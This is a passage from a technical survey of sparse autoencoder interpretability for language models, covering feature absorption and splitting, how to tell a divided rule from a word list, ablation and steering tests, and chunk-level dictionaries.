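$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the activations on "short" add up to $2 - \delta$. If "short" has probability $p_{11}$ and other S words have probability $p_{10}$, the expected penalty is proportional to $p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$. It is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the feature for S does not activate on "short".

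This version of the penalty leaves out the length of $d_2$, which grows with $\delta$. If the penalty includes that length, as in Templeton and colleagues' loss, the penalty on "short" is proportional to $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less than in the simple proof.

The proof applies beyond spelling. A feature for a relation can also have gaps if some narrower feature always occurs with it. In the earlier dictionary with a feature for "repeated *dog*", the repetition feature did not activate on "dog" for this reason.

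Many words usually appear with a rule but sometimes appear without it. Chanin and colleagues simulated this by letting the narrower component appear without the general one in 5% of cases. The SAE's general feature still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. If "wait" has this effect on a backtracking feature, the feature will fire more weakly on backtracking that contains "wait", producing a negative interaction in the two-by-two design. In another simulation, the strength of the general component varied. Its feature fired at only 0.22 when both components had strength 1, and did not fire when the general component's strength dropped to 0.75.

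Changing the type of SAE doesn't necessarily prevent absorption. The simulations also produced it in a version of the Top-K SAE, which has no explicit sparsity penalty. Its limit on the number of active features has an effect similar to a penalty's, because absorption leaves room for another feature to be active.

### Measuring splits and gaps

Feature splitting is often harmless. In one layer 0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This division is easy to understand, and the two features can be used together, but the gap at "short" is harder to anticipate.

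They detect ordinary splits with k-sparse probing, which first trains a probe on all the SAE's features with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It then keeps the $k$ features with the largest weights and trains an ordinary probe on only those. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ features raises F1 by more than 0.03, the extra feature counts as part of a split. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01, so the split consists of two features.

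The absorption rate measures the remaining gaps. Chanin and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Find the main features for a letter with k-sparse probing.
2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much ablating each active feature would reduce the correct letter's lead.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
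5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

This count is conservative because it leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly and words for which several features together represent the letter. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved information about the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating features at the original word has little effect.

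Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including several hundred public ones. The results depend on L0, the average number of features active on a token:

| Dictionary | Precision | Recall | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low L0 (few active features) | High | Low | More |
| High L0 (many active features) | Low | High | Less |
| About 65,000 features, compared with 16,000 | – | – | More |

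F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no feature matched the probe. The best L0 also differed between letters, so no single setting suits every concept. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak's replication found absorption rates from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 down to 1.0% at an L0 of 445, in layer 12 dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 features.

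Failing to find a general feature in a wide, very sparse dictionary is weak evidence that none exists. Such a dictionary tends to give precise features that miss many cases, so they will fail a test for missed cases.

### Twelve missing words

Suppose a researcher tests a candidate "starts with S" feature on 100 words that start with S and 100 that don't. The feature fires on 88 of the first group and 2 of the second. Its precision is 88/90, or about 98%, its recall is 88%, and its F1 is 0.93.

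Suppose a tester tries only ten of the S words and rejects the rule if the feature misses any. The chance that all ten are among the 88 the feature catches is about 26%, so the tester will probably reject the rule. A longer search for counterexamples, like the one Ma and colleagues ran, is even more likely to end in rejection.

A more careful tester checks which features fire on the 12 missed words. Suppose 11 of these words, including "short", each have their own feature that supplies the S direction, and ablating that feature removes most of the model's lead for S. If the probe is right on 97 of the 100 words, including all 12, the absorption rate is 11/97, or about 11%. The general feature and the 11 word features together cover 99 of the 100 words.

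That total is not yet evidence for a rule, because 100 separate word features would cover all 100 words without any rule. The decisive test uses new words that have no feature of their own. Two invented dictionaries show the difference:

| Words on which any feature in the group fires | General feature with gaps | List of words |
|---|---|---|
| Original S words, out of 100 | 99 | 99 |
| New S words without their own feature, out of 40 | 37 | 2 |
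| New words with other first letters, out of 40 | 1 | 2 |

On the original words the dictionaries look the same. On new words, the first still separates S from other letters and the second doesn't.

### Divisions that follow no word

Absorption leaves gaps that correspond to words, but a dictionary can also divide a simple distinction in ways that have no clear meaning. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tests GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The names in this sentence follow the pattern ABB, and starting with "John and Mary" instead changes the pattern to ABA.

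Averaging the model's activations for each pattern gave a direction. In more than 80% of cases, replacing one direction with the other changed the model's prediction in the same way as copying in activations from a sentence with the other pattern. The model therefore represents the order of the names simply enough that a dictionary could capture it with two features.

For one attention head in layer 10, SAEs trained on these sentences instead divided the distinction among ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small group of sentences with the same pattern, and the groups hardly overlapped. Makelov and colleagues, who call this division over-splitting, could find no clear meaning in the features.

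SAEs trained from different random starting points or on different sentences learned features that were more similar than expected by chance, so overfitting doesn't fully explain why SAEs divide a rule among token-specific features. Makelov and colleagues also simulated activations that form two round clouds, one for each value of a binary property. Even with unlimited data, an SAE with many suitably random features had a lower loss than one with a single feature per cloud, probably because the extra features can also describe the variation within each cloud.

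So even if the model has a stable direction for a rule, an SAE may not learn a single feature for it.

Some concepts also need more than one direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show that Mistral-7B represents the months as a ring, and that moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. Of the 77 features they selected from an ordinary SAE for their response to month names, the 12 most important accounted for only 28% of the activation on those names.

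A circle of radius 1 shows why so many features can be necessary. If only one feature may be active at a time, every point on the circle must lie close to some feature's direction. Keeping the error below 0.1 requires neighbouring directions to be no more than 11.5 degrees apart, which takes 32 features. If two may be active at once, three directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a concept with $d$ dimensions, size $t$ and at most $k < d$ active features, the number of features needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ is at least

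$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. A feature that fires only on "March" may therefore be one slice of a representation that covers the whole calendar.

### Telling a divided rule from a list of words

The first step is to train a linear probe for the rule and test it on new words. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can. A successful probe is evidence that such a boundary exists. If the probe succeeds but no single feature matches the rule, the dictionary may have divided a rule that one feature could have represented. If the probe fails, searching that layer for a single matching feature is unlikely to succeed.

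The next step is to group the features that might share the rule. Comparing decoder directions with the probe is a good start, but the cutoff has to be low because absorbing features typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Many unrelated features will also pass this cutoff, so ablation can then be used to narrow the group to features that affect the model's answer in the same way.

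Similar effects are evidence of a common rule only when the features' directions are also similar. Features for "Tokyo" and "Kyoto", for example, might both make "Japan" more likely without being parts of one rule. Features can also share a rule when their effects differ. The induction features each promote a different token, and Kissane and colleagues could group them only because the same attention head produced them.

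Grouping features that fire together misses some related features and joins some unrelated ones. A general feature never fires together with a word feature that has fully absorbed it. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports other pairs that fire together without any shared meaning. In one example, a feature that fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly whenever a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. A test based on firing alone therefore classified the political feature as a special case of the time feature.

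To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues train a probe to recognise when the narrower feature fires. If $p$ is the probe's direction, and $d_c$ and $d_g$ are the decoder directions of the narrower and the general feature, the score is

$$S = \min(p \cdot d_c,\; p \cdot d_g)$$

The score is high only if both features point towards the narrower concept. The political feature scored low with the time feature, while two features for more specific expressions of time scored high.

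The third step is to test the union of the group, which fires whenever any of its features fires. False alarms add up across features, so if each of 50 features fires wrongly on 0.5% of texts, independently of the others, the union fires wrongly on 22%. The researcher should therefore choose the group using one set of texts, measure its precision and recall on another, and compare it with a random group of the same size whose features fire about as often.

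The last step is to try words without a token-specific feature. Rare words are good candidates, since Cho and colleagues found few single-token features for them. The researcher should run each word in unrelated text to check that no feature responds mainly to it, then confirm that the model still follows the rule with that word. There are three main outcomes:

| Group fires on the new words | Model follows the rule with them | Likely explanation |
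|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A general feature with gaps |
| No | Yes | The model has the rule, but the dictionary has only token-specific parts of it |
| No | No | The model may know only particular words |

We should expect the second outcome from the induction family. If no feature exists for induction of "zebra", no feature in the group will activate, even when the model correctly predicts "zebra".

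### Absorption outside spelling

Much of the evidence on absorption comes from first letters, and it is unclear how well the measurements transfer. Ablation needs a prompt that the model can answer with one token, which is easy to write for spelling and hard to write for backtracking. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, therefore uses a version without ablation. It calculates how much of the activation $x$ along the probe's direction $p$ comes from each feature:

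$$\text{share}_i = \frac{f_i\, (d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

According to *AdaptiveK* (2025), SAEBench reports an average absorption fraction and a stricter rate of full absorption, in which the main features are inactive and one other feature supplies nearly all of the letter's direction. Chanin and colleagues had suggested this kind of measure to cover late layers and partial absorption.

The projection and ablation methods can disagree. For whether a word has a capital letter, kubadvorak reports a projection rate of 12%, compared with 3% for random directions, but found no absorption with the ablation method in 727 candidate words for Gemma-2-2B and 273 for Gemma-2-9B.

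When the two methods disagree like this, either could be wrong. A feature can contribute to a direction that the model doesn't use, and the projection method then reports absorption that has no effect on the answer. The ablation method requires one feature to have a clearly larger effect than all others, so it also gives zero when several features each contribute part of the effect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) doesn't resolve this because it excludes absorption from its audit, on the grounds that the metric diagnoses a particular fault and doesn't score quality. For a rule such as backtracking, it is safer to report both measures and read the words on which they differ.

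It is also uncertain how often features form the strict hierarchies that absorption theory assumes. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examined 916 links in which one feature seemed to contain another. In 99.6%, the two features shared fewer than half of their top eight entries. This suggests that one only predicts the context in which the other fires. The criterion probably misses some real hierarchies. For example, "short" is a special case of "starts with S", but the eight strongest examples of S words may not include it.

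### Dictionaries that protect general features

Since the training loss causes absorption, changing the loss may prevent it. A Matryoshka SAE divides its features into nested groups, such as the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000, and each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The first group is too small to have a feature for every word, so its features have to be general.

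The earlier example with $f_1$ and $f_2$ shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the S feature is in the first group and the "short" feature is only in a later one. If the S feature does not fire on "short", the first group reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is $\|f_1 + f_2\|^2 = 2$. If the S feature fires, the error is $\|f_2\|^2 = 1$. Absorption therefore raises the first group's squared error by 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it reduces the sparsity penalty by at most 0.1 × (2 − 1.41) = 0.06, so it no longer lowers the total loss. This protection disappears if both features are in the same group.

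*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on simulated data with known hierarchies. In an ordinary SAE, general features stopped firing whenever a narrower one fired, but the Matryoshka SAE did not have this problem. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEBench results for the language model Gemma-2-2B also show much less absorption and splitting with Matryoshka SAEs than with other designs.

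Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE imposes the hierarchy directly. It assigns each narrower feature a parent and lets it fire only when the parent fires:

$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if the parent fires} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the "starts with S" feature is the parent of the "short" feature, it must be active whenever the "short" feature is. But the SAE has to learn which features belong together, and a general feature that isn't the assigned parent can still be silent when the specific feature fires.

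Cao and colleagues compared several designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 features. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than a Top-K SAE. The Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka SAE in small dictionaries and about equally well in large ones. It also found more pairs that passed the test of shared meaning, though some of its assigned pairs still failed. However, many of its features never fire.

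Dalili and Mahdavi propose subspace-aware SAEs, which give each concept a group of directions instead of one. In GPT-2, this reduced absorption for letters and for families of related concepts, but made reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

These results make the newer designs a sensible place to look next when a feature fails on particular words. If a Matryoshka SAE for the same layer has a feature that fires on all 100 S words, the 12 gaps came from the first dictionary, not the model. Finding no such feature is weaker evidence, because Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same general features appear in every run. Matryoshka training also doesn't create a general direction that the model lacks, so a family like the induction features could remain divided in any of these dictionaries.

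## Testing what a feature does to the model's output

The tests so far mostly concern when a feature fires. A feature might fire on every case of copying without affecting the answer, or it might make the model more likely to write one particular word in every context. To test for these effects, a researcher changes the feature's activation while the model runs and compares the outputs.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

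Ablation subtracts feature $j$'s contribution from the activation vector $x$, and steering adds a chosen amount $c$ of its decoder direction $d_j$. Interchange gives the feature the activation it has in another text, whose vector is $x'$:

$$\text{ablation: } x - f_j(x)\,d_j \qquad \text{steering: } x + c\,d_j \qquad \text{interchange: } x + \left(f_j(x') - f_j(x)\right) d_j$$

*CAuSE* (2025) describes interchange for single neurons, which means saving a neuron's value from one input and holding it fixed while the network processes another. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains that steering makes the same edit in every text, while ablation's edit depends on how strongly the feature fires. Ablation therefore does nothing where the feature doesn't fire.

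A token feature should push the same token everywhere. A rule feature should push whatever the rule demands in each context. Take two prompts that demonstrate copying, "red → red, big → big, apple →" and the same prompt with "car" as its last word. A third prompt demonstrates opposites: "wet → dry, big → small, cold →". With invented numbers, the logits might change as follows:

| Test | Feature for the token "apple" | Feature for copying |
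|---|---|---|
| Ablate in the "apple" prompt | "apple" −2 | "apple" −2 |
| Ablate in the "car" prompt | No change | "car" −2 |
| Steer in the "car" prompt | "apple" +2 | "car" +2 |
| Interchange, from the "apple" prompt into the "car" prompt | "apple" +2 | No change |
| Interchange, from the "apple" prompt into the opposites prompt | "apple" +2 | "cold" +2 |

The first test can't distinguish the two features. In the fourth, the copying feature already has the same activation in both prompts, so the interchange changes nothing. The last test is the most informative because "cold" doesn't appear in the "apple" prompt and is the wrong answer in the opposites prompt, so only copying would favour it.

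The edit to the residual stream always lies along $d_j$, so any difference between contexts must come from later layers. For example, a later attention head might respond to the copying direction by copying the word before the arrow. After the last layer, only normalisation and the conversion to logits remain, so a feature there affects nearly the same tokens in every text. These predictions therefore apply best to features with several layers after them.

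A feature with a constant effect can also still depend on relations. The induction feature for "board" makes "board" more likely wherever it fires, but it fires only when the earlier text contains the right pattern.

### A cloud of effects for each feature

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure how much a feature's effect varies from text to text. They applied it to three SAEs of different types for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features.

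They distinguish value-like features, which carry fixed information such as a fact about Paris, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. A rule feature would be pointer-like. Five tasks supplied the candidates:

| Task | What the model has to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | Find an earlier run of random words and write the word that followed it | Pointer-like |
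| Word content | Write the label that the prompt assigns to certain words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell" | Pointer-like |
| Invented rules | Complete "Every storpist is a" from an earlier example | Pointer-like |
| Word translation | Translate a new word after a few examples | Mixed |
| City and country | Name the country of a city | Value-like |

For each of the first four tasks, Hoang and colleagues wrote 50,000 prompts that the model answers correctly, in 1,000 families with different examples or patterns. They kept a feature if it was active at the last token in at least 90% of all prompts, and in at least 90% of the prompts within at least 90% of the families. For the city task, they used an interchange test, searching for the features needed to make the model answer "Japan" for Paris without changing other facts about the city, such as its language.

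Before comparing effects, they checked that the features from the first four tasks matter at all. They ablated all the features for a task together, then did the same with random sets of equal size that fire about as often and as strongly. The results for the Top-K SAE were:

| Task | Features | Accuracy after ablating them | Accuracy after ablating random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
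| Word content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Word translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Accuracy was 100% before ablation because the test included only prompts that the model answered correctly. The selected features matter as a group, but the test doesn't show that each one does. The effect also depends on the dictionary. In the ordinary ReLU SAE, ablating the five copying features lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random sets.

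To measure one feature's effect in context $c$, Hoang and colleagues ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with and without the feature and subtracted the logits:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \text{logits}\left(\hat{x}^{(c)} - f_j^{(c)} d_j\right) - \text{logits}\left(\hat{x}^{(c)}\right)$$

Using the reconstruction in both runs prevents its errors from appearing as an effect of the feature. Repeating this in up to 64 contexts gives a cloud of effects. The first statistic is the average cosine similarity between the effects in different contexts:

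$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos\left(\Delta_j^{(i)}, \Delta_j^{(k)}\right)$$

In the invented example, ablating the copying feature lowers only the logit for "apple" in one prompt and only the logit for "car" in the other, so the similarity between the two effects is 0. A feature that lowers only "apple" in both prompts has a similarity of 1. If the average similarity is low, further tests check whether the effects lie along one line in opposite directions, form a few clusters or span only a few dimensions. Effects that span many dimensions are diffuse. The effects of a copying feature tested on 64 different answers, each with its own logit, would span 64 dimensions.

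The table adds up the results from all three SAEs. It leaves out 8,750 value-like features that had measurable effects in fewer than eight contexts. The pointer-like column includes the mixed translation task and counts a feature once for each task it was selected for.

| Shape of the cloud | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 (1%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| A few dimensions | 3 (1%) | 2,032 (19%) |
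| One line with two directions, or a few clusters | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| None of the shapes fits | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |

Hoang and colleagues emphasise that 74 of the 80 pointer-like features with an identified shape (93%) have diffuse effects. We would expect this of rule features, since copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise different logits.

### Diffuse effects don't prove a rule

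The same calculation for value-like features gives 2,589 out of 4,672, or 55%. A diffuse cloud is only about 1.7 times as common among pointer-like features, so it is weak evidence about any one feature. Almost no value-like feature has a single shared direction either, so the simple prediction for features with fixed content also usually fails. However, the fixed content here is a fact about a city rather than a token, and the study has no group of token-identity features for comparison. The ablations of single-token features described earlier measured only the logit of one expected token.

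A token feature can easily affect the predictions for many different words. Suppose a feature fires only on "not". Removing it changes the probabilities of one set of words after "The soup is not" and another set after "The jury found him not". The effects vary with the context, even though one word fully explains when the feature fires.

The selection method could also select token features. Translation prompts end in "German:", so a feature for the colon would be active in all of them. This is less likely with literal copying, because the last token is a random word. In the Top-K SAE, four of the five copying features were also among the nine for word content. These four may serve more than one task, or they may respond to lists of unrelated words, which both tasks use.

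A more direct test would check whether ablating the feature mainly affects the answer that the rule requires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a suitable measure on a toy model, dividing the drop in the intended output by the average size of the change in all other outputs. For a rule feature, the intended output would vary with the context. If ablation lowers the logit for "apple" by 2 in one prompt and the logit for "car" by 2 in another, while other logits change by 0.1 on average, the ratio is 20 in both prompts, even though the affected tokens differ. The ratio should fall towards 1 in prompts where the model doesn't use the rule.

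### Twenty-two shared features and one translation switch

Finding the same feature in several languages is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that start translation in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. The researchers varied the source, target and instruction languages. In each of four settings, they looked for features often active at certain prompt positions, such as just before the source text. They then kept those whose ablation changed the model's hidden state in nearly the same direction each time.

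By coincidence, 22 features passed in all four settings in each model. Nguyen and colleagues then ablated each one or doubled its activation at the last token of the prompt. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score that was between about 52 and 78 for the unmodified models. Only one feature per model consistently improved translation when doubled and harmed it when ablated, with large effects. These were feature 5717 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 and feature 2456 in layer 20 of Gemma 3. Their effects on COMET were:

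| Setting | Gemma 2, doubled | Gemma 2, ablated | Gemma 3, doubled | Gemma 3, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, English instruction | +4.61 | −5.85 | +1.40 | −3.29 |
| Chinese to English, Chinese instruction | +2.33 | −0.49 | +1.45 | −3.49 |
| Chinese to Japanese, Chinese instruction | +5.22 | −3.96 | +2.23 | −3.78 |
| Chinese to Japanese, English instruction | +3.66 | −4.79 | +0.59 | −4.15 |
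| Range over 23 settings | +1.00 to +7.46 | −0.49 to −8.93 | −0.41 to +2.50 | +0.03 to −4.95 |

The Gemma 3 feature had effects of the wrong sign only in the Arabic-to-English setting with an Arabic instruction, where neither effect was significant.

The other 21 features show why a researcher needs to test both ablating and doubling a feature. Ablating feature 273 in layer 12 of Gemma 3 lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, far more than ablating the translation feature did, so an ablation test alone would have ranked feature 273 first. But doubling it also lowered the score in all four settings. The model seems to require that feature at about its normal strength, which doesn't mean the feature turns translation on.

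The translation feature stands out more clearly in Gemma 2 than in Gemma 3. Six other Gemma 3 features also had effects of the expected sign in all eight comparisons, most of them much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues tested features only one at a time, so their results don't rule out that several of the weaker ones work together. The filter for a consistent direction could also have removed rule features whose effects vary with context.

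The Gemma 2 feature seems to trigger the translation task rather than determine which words the model uses. When the model translated from English to Chinese, the researchers' language detector rejected 36% of its answers as not Chinese. Doubling the feature lowered that share to 22%, and ablating it raised the share to 53%. After ablation, the model sometimes summarised the text in English or treated it as a request for advice. No particular output token could explain effects in so many target languages.

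Part of the effect may still be a push away from English. Ablating the Gemma 2 feature lowered the score by at most 1.6 points when the target language was English, compared with up to 8.9 for other targets. But a push away from English can't explain the whole effect, because doubling the feature also improved translation into English. Doubling had little effect on summaries or on finding names in non-English text, which suggests that the feature is specific to translation. This evidence is weak, though, because the model did so badly on those tasks.

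### Features that carry out a task

Other tasks have similar features. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, studied prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Averaging the residual stream at the arrows over many prompts gives a task vector. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task.

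To find out which features make up a task vector, Kharlapenko and colleagues gave each feature a weight $\theta_i$ and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

The first term is the model's loss on the task when the weighted features replace the task vector. The second pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Across several models, this method removed 50% to 80% of the features while keeping the task vector's effect.

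Some of the remaining features are "task-execution features". Steering with most of these improved performance on one task and hardly affected unrelated tasks. The feature for opposites can't simply promote a fixed token, since the right answer is "slow" after "fast" and "small" after "big".

The optimisation chose features for their effect on the task, so some of their success in steering is due to selection. Their activation in ordinary text is more independent evidence of what they encode. The feature for opposites fires on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the word that completes the pair. In the prompts with arrows, about 90% of the activation of task-execution features falls on the arrows, so a screen for token concentration could easily misclassify these features as arrow detectors.

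Kharlapenko and colleagues also found task-detection features, which fire on the answers in the prompt's examples, where the task has been completed. Ablating them substantially weakened the matching task-execution features for most tasks, even with attention patterns held fixed. This links the features that detect a rule in the examples to those that apply it to a new word.

Steering with one feature could make the model start a task, but stopping it from doing a task required ablating several hundred. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains why ablation can understate a feature's role: if several features carry the same information, ablating one leaves the others in place. A weak effect from ablating a single feature is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use it. Brinkmann and colleagues brought their grammar probes close to chance by ablating a whole set of multilingual features.

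### Combining a country with a relation

A feature that encodes a rule should also work with a new subject. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of features in Gemma-2-2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations over a prompt correlated above 0.9, removed features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens, and treated each connected group as a component.

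Some components correspond to a country and others to a relation, such as "capital" or "language". When the prompt asked for the capital of China, ablating the China component and amplifying the Nigeria component changed the answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja". Replacing the capital component with the language component gave "Chinese". Making both changes gave "English", Nigeria's official language.

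Deng and colleagues tested each kind of change on country facts, word translation and changes to verbs. The average success rates were:

| What they changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or word | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For country facts, using only the most influential feature of each component lowered the three rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. A single feature therefore produces much of the effect, but the whole group produces more.

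The language component leads to "Chinese" for China and "English" for Nigeria, which is the main prediction for a rule, but a component for a class of words could do the same. Suppose the China component adds 3 to the logits of "Beijing", "yuan" and "Chinese", and the language component adds 3 to the logits of all language names. Then "Chinese" gains 6 and no other word gains more than 3, so the model answers correctly without any feature for the relation between a country and its language.

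The failures partly support this explanation. When Deng and colleagues changed only the relation, steering towards synonyms or opposites never worked, and opposites don't form a fixed class of words. But steering towards the past tense never worked either, and past-tense verbs form a class, so the explanation isn't complete. A better test would use two relations whose answers belong to the same class. For example, Nigeria's capital is Abuja and its largest city is Lagos, so a component that only promotes Nigerian cities couldn't determine which one the model outputs.

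One of the verb components may be lexical too. When Deng and colleagues steered the model towards the past tense of "sink", it sometimes wrote "sought" or "slid". They suggest that the component may represent words beginning with "s".

### Why successful steering doesn't settle the matter

Steering can produce the expected behaviour for reasons unrelated to a feature's label. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that several features can influence the same behaviour, and that one intervention can affect many behaviours.

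Backtracking is especially hard to test because the model's output becomes part of its input. A feature that only raises the probability of "wait" could lengthen the reasoning, because a doubt or a second attempt is likely to follow that word. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that banning such words, without intervening on any features, made models reason more briefly and directly.

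Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Changing these features led the model to behave in different ways, such as starting again, recalling facts or double-checking, which suggests that some of them do more than promote a word. However, promoting the word alone could also have different results at different points. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), "wait" tends to introduce a new line of thought before the model becomes confident in an answer, and a check afterwards. One way to test this would be to steer the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait" or close substitutes. If the model still backtracks more often, the feature does more than promote the word.

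Higher accuracy after steering is even less specific evidence of what a feature encodes than backtracking is. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), steering a feature for surprise in conversation made the model write phrases such as "Wait, let me see" and answer more questions correctly. But steering randomly chosen conversational features also raised accuracy, by about four percentage points more than steering random features of other kinds.

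Lin and colleagues steered large sets of features in a DeepSeek-R1 model on MATH-500. Steering the 20% of features with the highest nonlocality raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.1%, a gain of 4.6 points. Steering a random set of the same size raised it by 3.6 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing features that read a lot of context. In two other models, steering the high-nonlocality features lowered accuracy.

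Lin and colleagues also audited 25 features that a published method selects for strengthening a model's refusal of harmful requests. Such features might seem to recognise harmful intent. Instead, 21 of the 25 fired almost only at the first position of the text, whatever the request was about. Their nonlocality was 0, because no earlier position could influence them. Lin and colleagues steered the two groups separately and measured how often the model handled 404 harmful requests safely in a held-out test:

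| Steering | Size of the edit | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 88.7% |
| The 21 first-position features | 2.04 | 91.1% |
| The 4 features that respond to content | 2.40 | 50.4% |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% |

The first-position features did far better than a random direction of the same size, so their effect is real. But they can't be detecting harmful intent, and the features that do respond to content gave no benefit. The larger random direction achieved about 70% of the improvement from all 25 features. Someone who compared the features only with the unsteered model would have attributed that part of the improvement to the features.

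The effect of steering can also depend on its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested a feature in a small Qwen model whose label concerns statements such as "as an AI". Without steering, the model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At one positive strength it instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though often incoherently, and at twice that strength the statements disappeared. A feature in a Gemma model showed a clearer switch, from these statements to a collective "we". A test at a single strength would have missed the change in both cases.

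Strong steering can also degrade the text. The usual checks for loops and unusual length missed this in some settings where word variety had fallen to a third of normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measure word variety, and compare each feature with random directions that distort the residual stream by the same amount.

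## Training dictionaries on passages instead of single tokens

A feature may respond to particular words because the model represents little else at that layer, or because the dictionary's training favours such features. To help distinguish these explanations, a researcher can retrain the dictionary using the same language model, layer and text, changing only what it has to reconstruct. If features for abstract relations then appear, the activations contained the information and the first dictionary did not isolate it.

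Dooms and Wilhelm's SAEs used a lookup table but still reconstructed one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026) trains SAEs on whole passages instead.

### Averaging and predicting passages

A chunk-level SAE represents a chunk, which is a run of consecutive tokens, by a single vector. If chunk A has $L_A$ tokens with activations $h_t$, that vector is their average:

$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L_A} \sum_{t \in A} h_t$$

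The simplest version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs this average. Cross-Chunk instead uses it to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk B, and uses B to predict A. With $\hat{y}(\mu)$ for the SAE's output, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\right)$$

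The language model processes chunks A and B separately, so the activations for A contain nothing copied from B. A limit of 128 active features per vector, on average, replaces the sparsity penalty. The first two versions also include a small loss term that revives inactive features. A third version, Joint-Chunk, reconstructs A with all its features and predicts B with half of them.

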